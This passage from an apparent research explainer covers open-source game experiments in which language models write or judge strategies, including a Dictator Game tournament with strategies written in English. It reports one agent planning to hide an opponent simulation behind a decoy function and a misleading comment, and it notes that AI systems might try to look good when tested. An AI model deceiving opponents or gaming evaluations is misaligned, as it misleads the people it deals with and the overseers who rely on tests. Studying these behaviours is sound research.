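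Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which programs were meant to mislead. It could see each agent's private plan, which the opponent couldn't, so its verdicts measure how often agents tried to deceive, not how often they succeeded. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always moved predictably. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and hide the simulation behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. But the finished program contained neither, and anyone who read it could see the simulation. The agent could exploit the opponent without the disguise because the opponent was predictable.

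In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. It wrote the two programs in each pair independently, so they couldn't rely on identical text as CliqueBot does. Over ten games of 20 rounds, 85.5% of their moves were cooperative. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. It's unclear whether this solves CliqueBot's problem, because the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on strategies such as tit for tat. Two programs that followed this advice could have cooperated without detecting any similarity.

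### Nine strategies in plain English

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short text in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either split them equally with the recipient or take them all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies.

The value of a payment grows more slowly than its size, so 30 units are worth 3.43 points and 60 are worth 4.11. A dictator who shares therefore loses 0.68 points, while the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy can share five times without a net loss if this persuades one more dictator to share with it.

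Nine strategies played every other strategy and themselves, in both roles, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

| Strategy | Shares with | Times it shared | Times others or its copy shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who aren't too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
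| Conditional cooperator | Those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Generous and Selfish are the easiest strategies to predict, and they came last. Selfish earned little because only Generous shared with it. Generous never betrays anyone, but four strategies took everything from it, including two (Conditional cooperator and Intelligence) that shared with everyone except Generous and Selfish. Being readable helped the strategies whose sharing depended on the recipient, but it let others exploit Generous, which shared regardless. Cooperation coalition came a close second, partly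 by taking from four strategies that shared with it.

Chivalry treats others as they would treat Generous. Cooperation coalition would take from Generous, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return. Both are willing to share with cooperators and punish defectors, but they disagree about whether to protect or punish people who are generous to everyone. Two agents can therefore fight even when they read each other accurately and both intend to reward cooperation.

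Glass also modelled populations in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection, Generous almost died out from about 80% of random starting points. From the other 20%, it survived as about a sixth of the population because Chivalry lowered the payoff from exploiting it. This second outcome was stable only when the stakes were large enough, with more than about 26 units to divide. None of the contests between language models had real stakes, since the models neither gain nor lose anything by scoring points, and the experiments on people involved small sums.

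The ranking depends heavily on which strategies take part. Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by only 0.05 points. Without Chivalry, Cooperation coalition would have won by about 2.7 points. Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have the same weakness. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a much larger tournament using a library of more than 250 strategies. The best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th in it.

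Another judge might also have read the texts differently, so Glass had two other models rejudge all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 on 78. All the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is generous enough to defectors for Cooperation coalition to punish it. This suggests the results don't depend on one model's quirks, although models trained on similar text could share misreadings.

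Some decisions have no single correct reading. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent. A theorem determines what two FairBots do, but for Mirror the judge had to choose. It decided that the copies share, because it classified Mirror as a cooperative strategy in the tradition of tit for tat. If it had decided that copies of Mirror take from each other, Universalizability would have had to take from Mirror, and Mirror would have taken from Universalizability in return. With everything else unchanged, Mirror would have dropped from first place to fifth.

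The game also rules out the kind of cheating that is hardest to detect. A player can't promise one thing and do another, because the judge applies the same text that the other players see. Glass points out that outside the game, people would have to investigate how an AI system really behaves, and the system might be trying to look good in those tests.
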